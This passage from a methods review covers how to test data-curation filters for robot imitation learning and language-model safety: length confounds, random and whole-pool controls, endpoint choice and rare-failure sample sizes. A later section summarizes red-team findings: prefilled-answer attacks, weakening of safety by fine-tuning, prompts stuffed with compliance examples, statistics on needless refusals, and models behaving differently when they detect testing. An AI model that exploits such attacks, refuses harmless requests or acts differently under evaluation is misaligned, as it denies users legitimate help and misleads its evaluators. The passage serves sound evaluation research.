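The best detector of defective episodes was gripper timing, which gives low scores to episodes where the gripper opens early. But the policy trained on the episodes it kept succeeded only 13.3% of the time. Bedi found that it kept defective episodes in which the gripper opened a little later than in the others, and discarded some sound ones. Across the seven scores, the rank correlation between AUROC and policy success works out at about 0.07 (Bedi gives −0.14), so how well a score detected defects barely predicted how well the policy performed.

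But only 16 episodes were sound, so at least 44 of the 60 that each filter kept must have been defective. Even a perfect ranking would have left a training set that was 73% defective, compared with 80% before filtering. It is hard to see how such a small change could raise success from 3.3% to 90.0%, and Bedi doesn't explain it. The paper suggests that filtering by likeness to the average clean path removes the most harmful episodes even if it ranks the rest badly, but the 44 or more remaining defective episodes also showed the arm dropping the bowl.

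One possible explanation is that the policy was near a tipping point. The gripper either opens during the lift or it doesn't, so removing a few episodes could change the outcome of nearly every trial. Results in *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (Bedi, 2026) fit this explanation. Without any filter, pools with the same 80% defect rate gave average success rates of 10.7%, 64.0% and 13.3% on three tasks, although Bedi writes that success fell to single digits on all three. With one filter, five runs on the second task had success rates of 90%, 3%, 0%, 97% and 100%.

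The same paper tested dividing each episode into phases, such as grasping and lifting, and scoring each phase with whichever score works best there. This was never the best of the three strategies compared, and it was the worst on two of the three tasks. Bedi argues that averaging one useful ranking with three useless ones weakens the useful one, and recommends finding the single score that tracks the defect. However, gripper timing did track the defect in the LIBERO audit, and filtering by it produced one of the worst policies.

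The LIBERO audit is therefore good evidence that AUROC isn't enough for choosing a filter, but weak evidence about which filter to choose. Repeating the audit with a threshold that keeps 16 episodes instead of 60 would show how much of the mismatch came from keeping so many defective episodes.

### Scores that measure episode length

A score can seem excellent at detecting defective episodes because it measures episode length. In the LIBERO pool, successful episodes ended after about 325 steps, while defective ones ran to the 500-step limit. On the full recordings, five scores, including length, had a perfect AUROC of 1.000. Bedi then cut every episode to its first 324 steps. The AUROC for length fell to 0.500 because all the episodes were now equally long, while nearest neighbours fell to 0.712 and outlier detection to 0.440.

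Bassi (2026), in *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success*, found the same problem in real recordings, the drink-can episodes from the six operators described earlier. Spectral arc length, a published score that measures how jagged the record of the arm's speed is, separated experienced from inexperienced operators with an AUROC of 0.952. Episode length alone reached 0.957, because the inexperienced operators took about twice as long.

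Among episodes of 140 to 175 steps, where length was no longer informative, the score's AUROC fell to 0.628. The AUROC of mean jerk, a cruder measure of how abruptly acceleration changes, rose from 0.584 to 0.896. Only seven of those 40 episodes came from inexperienced operators, so the exact figures are uncertain, but Bassi saw mean jerk overtake the score in the same way on the square-nut task.

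For another score, the dependence on length follows from the mathematics. Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, break down the gripper's path into frequencies and add up the power at all of them, on the theory that jerky movement has more power at high frequencies. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CuraEval*, point out that this total is

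W = T Σ ‖x(t)‖² = T² × (average of ‖x(t)‖²),

where T is the number of steps and x(t) is the gripper's position at step t. If two episodes have the same average squared position and one lasts twice as long, it gets four times the score, however smooth it is. Putting the positions in random order wouldn't change the score at all. On the square-nut task, the ranking by this score had a correlation of 0.999 with the ranking by length.

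Episode length can still be useful. When Xu and colleagues trained a policy on the shortest half of the square-nut episodes, it succeeded in 76.5% of trials, compared with 70.7% for a random half. But an engineer who knows this can measure length directly instead of using a complicated score, and can ask whether the robot needs short episodes. A preference for them could remove examples of slow, careful driving in snow. Text data needs the same check, since the episodes that LARF scored worst were much longer than average.

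### Random subsets and the whole pool

*CuraEval* compares each filter with random subsets of the same size and with the whole pool. Xu and colleagues used 300 successful episodes per task from the same six operators and trained mainly diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise. These are the success rates on the square-nut task, where training on all 300 episodes gave 79.7%:

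| Share kept | Random subset | Shortest episodes | CUPID | Most varied paths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.8% | 41.7% |
| 50% | 70.7% | 76.5% | 77.2% | 68.5% |
| 75% | 76.3% | 80.4% | 82.0% | 77.0% |

With 25% of the episodes kept, even the best filter in the study scored 13.7 percentage points below training on the whole pool. With 50% kept, choosing the shortest episodes clearly beat random selection but still did worse than training on the whole pool. None of these filters used a trusted set, but the same comparison applies to filters that do.

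No filter had a statistically significant advantage over the whole pool after correction for multiple comparisons, but filtering may still have helped. For CUPID at 75% retention, the data are compatible with anything from a 1.5-point loss to a 6.1-point gain.

The episodes each filter kept help to explain the worst result. At 25% retention, the filter in the last column, adapted from Luo and colleagues' measure of variety, kept 51 episodes from the least skilled operators and two from the most skilled. Choosing by length kept three and 60. Operator skill wasn't the whole explanation, though. Two versions of another variety-based filter kept the same number of episodes from each skill level, yet the resulting policies succeeded 47.0% and 58.0% of the time.

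Bassi ran a similar comparison on 3,900 machine-generated episodes, of which 18.4% were successful. A policy trained on a random half succeeded in 36.0% of trials, compared with 24.0% for one trained on the half chosen by Trajectory-Envelope Distance, which gives better scores to movements close to a smoothed version of themselves. In a failed episode that Bassi examined, the arm mostly hovered while opening and closing its gripper, and such small movements stay close to a smooth path. A better filter could have helped, since a policy trained on only the successful episodes succeeded in 89.2% of trials.

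Whether the filter helps also depends on the policy. Filtering by jerk didn't help the policy in that test, where success was 33.2%, but it raised a diffusion policy's success from 11.6% with a random half of the episodes to 21.2%. An engineer therefore has to test the filter with the kind of policy that will be used.

Filtering can help much more when the pool is worse. Sojib and colleagues removed half of a set of recordings by 15 people without robotics expertise. Policies trained on the remaining half succeeded more often than policies trained on the full set, with success rising from 31% to 86% on the can task and from 44% to 79% on the nut task. They didn't test policies trained on a random half, but random removal would be very unlikely to produce gains this large. Their score may again have worked mainly by removing long episodes, which in this dataset often contained repeated attempts.

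They also fine-tuned a robot model to open a microwave, using demonstrations by five older adults. Average success rose from 15% with all the demonstrations to 38% with only the best-scoring 60% of them. They tested each policy in only 20 trials, so the average is more informative than any one person's result.

### A test plan

1. Fix the endpoint. Before training, write down the main measure, the retention rate, when in training to test the policy, and how many runs to do.
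2. Set aside test situations that played no part in building the filter or choosing its threshold.
3. Train policies on the filtered data and on several random subsets of the same size.
4. Train policies on the whole pool, with the same settings. Don't borrow the result from another paper. Sojib and colleagues report 87% for the whole pool on the square-nut task, while Xu and colleagues got 79.7% with a different implementation and data split.
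5. Control for length. Compare the filter with one that uses length alone, and check whether the score still works among episodes of similar length.
6. Repeat everything with several random seeds.
7. Inspect what the filter removed. Count the rejects by operator, situation and outcome, and read or watch a random sample.

Comparing the filter with both controls shows what to change:

| Compared with random subsets | Compared with the whole pool | Likely meaning |
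| --- | --- | --- |
| Better | Better | The filter helped |
| Better | Worse | The filter chose well but discarded too much, so loosen the threshold or down-weight instead |
| Same | Better | Training on less data helped, and the score added nothing |
| Worse | Worse | The filter removed useful episodes |

A safety filter may be worthwhile even if it makes the model somewhat less capable. The engineer should decide in advance how much loss is acceptable, such as two percentage points, and check that the whole confidence interval for the loss stays within that limit. Failing to find a statistically significant loss isn't enough, because a test with too few samples can miss a substantial loss.

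The endpoint needs to be fixed in advance because the choice can reverse the result. Xu and colleagues first tested each policy at several points in training, with 50 trials each time, and reported the best result. Keeping the shortest 75% of the nut episodes seemed to raise success from 76.7% to 86.7%. They then tested only the final version of each policy, with 200 trials and the same test seed for all of them. For the same three training seeds, success was 80.5% with the whole pool and 79.5% with the filter. Several things changed between the two evaluations, so nobody knows which one mattered most.

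Reporting the best of many noisy test results tends to overstate a policy's success rate. Suppose a policy's true success rate is 80% throughout training, and someone tests it at 20 points with 50 trials each. The best of the 20 results will typically be about 90%. The overstatement is larger for policies with noisier results, so it doesn't necessarily cancel out when comparing two policies.

The number of training runs needed depends on how much the success rate varies between runs. If the standard deviation is five points, an engineer needs about 17 runs per group for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point improvement, or six per group for a ten-point improvement. If it is 40 points, similar to that of nearest-neighbour filtering in the LIBERO audit, detecting a ten-point improvement takes about 250 runs per group. More trials of the same trained policy can't replace these runs, because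 they only measure that policy more precisely.

Results from only a few runs can be misleading. When Bassi used five runs per group, all four filters seemed to make the policy worse than both controls. With ten runs, only the harm from Trajectory-Envelope Distance remained clear after correcting for multiple comparisons.

### Attacks, needless refusals and ability

For a language model, an engineer should run the same controls on a safety test, using more than one kind of attack. In Junbo Zhang and colleagues' *DataShield*, one model fine-tuned without a filter complied with 61.75% of one set of harmful requests and 34.48% of another. If the engineer used one set to choose the threshold, testing on the other is fairer.

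Testing a filtered model with only direct harmful requests may miss unsafe behaviour that remains. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) removed explicitly unsafe text from a model's early training data. The model could refuse direct requests, but attacks that supplied the start of the answer still worked 30.6% of the time. After further fine-tuning on harmless data, attacks succeeded 43.2% of the time. Removing everything related to unsafe subjects made the model safer but much less capable.

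A filter can help a model resist one attack but make it more vulnerable to another. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested a model trained on data from which a filter had removed toxic and harmful text. The model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning, and it seemed more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of compliance.

Attack success rates also depend on the attacker's strength, so a low rate may mean only that the attacker was weak. *Follow the Gradient* used a fairly small model to plan its multi-turn attacks, and the researchers think this is why the attacks succeeded less often than in the original work on that attack.

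A model can also pass a safety test by refusing too much. The SafeTulu researchers measured this with harmless prompts that sound dangerous. These are the shares that each model wrongly refused:

| Model | All of Tulu 3 | 20% removed at random | Removed by a judge | SafeTulu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 65.3% | 69.7% | 69.2% | 65.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 70.9% | 61.6% | 70.0% | 67.1% |
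| Olmo 2 1B | 49.5% | 47.7% | 57.3% | 51.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.6% | 63.8% | 73.5% | 66.5% |

SafeTulu reduced needless refusals in three of the four models compared with the full dataset, but increased them in three of the four compared with random removal. Many of these differences are within the uncertainty of three runs, but they show why both controls are necessary. The judge lowered attack success on Llama 3.1 8B by three points but raised needless refusals by about five, so some of its apparent safety may have come from refusing more requests in general.

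### Rare failures

A policy can do well on average and still fail dangerously once in a thousand attempts. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p or higher with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces bounds of this kind back to 1934. Even one failure makes the requirement considerably larger:

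| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

Robot tests are often far smaller. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes an exam of 100 episodes that a robot skill passes only if it never triggers a safety abort. A skill that aborts 1% of the time will pass 37% of such exams. When the researchers retested four borderline skills in 300 new layouts, all four completed the task 96% to 97% of the time, but their abort rates ranged from almost zero to 3–4%.

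*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers testing a language model with 520 harmful prompts. If the model gives no harmful answers, that is strong evidence against a harm rate of 1%, but it hardly distinguishes a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. Someone who thought those two rates equally likely before the test should still give the higher one a 44% chance afterwards.

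Improving the attacks can be more useful than adding prompts. If an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, its failure against a new model lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. An attack that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models provides no evidence about whether the new model is safe.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If someone tests 100 rewordings of each of 30 requests, and the model treats all rewordings of a request alike, the 3,000 trials count as only 30 independent ones. With no failures, they rule out failure rates above about 10%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent trials would give. Kaur also warns that a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, and more trials of the same kind won't correct for that.

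Showing that a filter reduced the rate of a rare failure takes even more trials than showing that the failure is rare. If filtering halves the rate from 0.2% to 0.1%, an engineer needs about 23,500 trials of each policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Starting the trials in dangerous situations, such as with the bowl already slipping, produces more failures and so requires fewer trials. These trials measure the failure rate only in those situations, so the engineer also needs a separate estimate of how often they occur in ordinary use.
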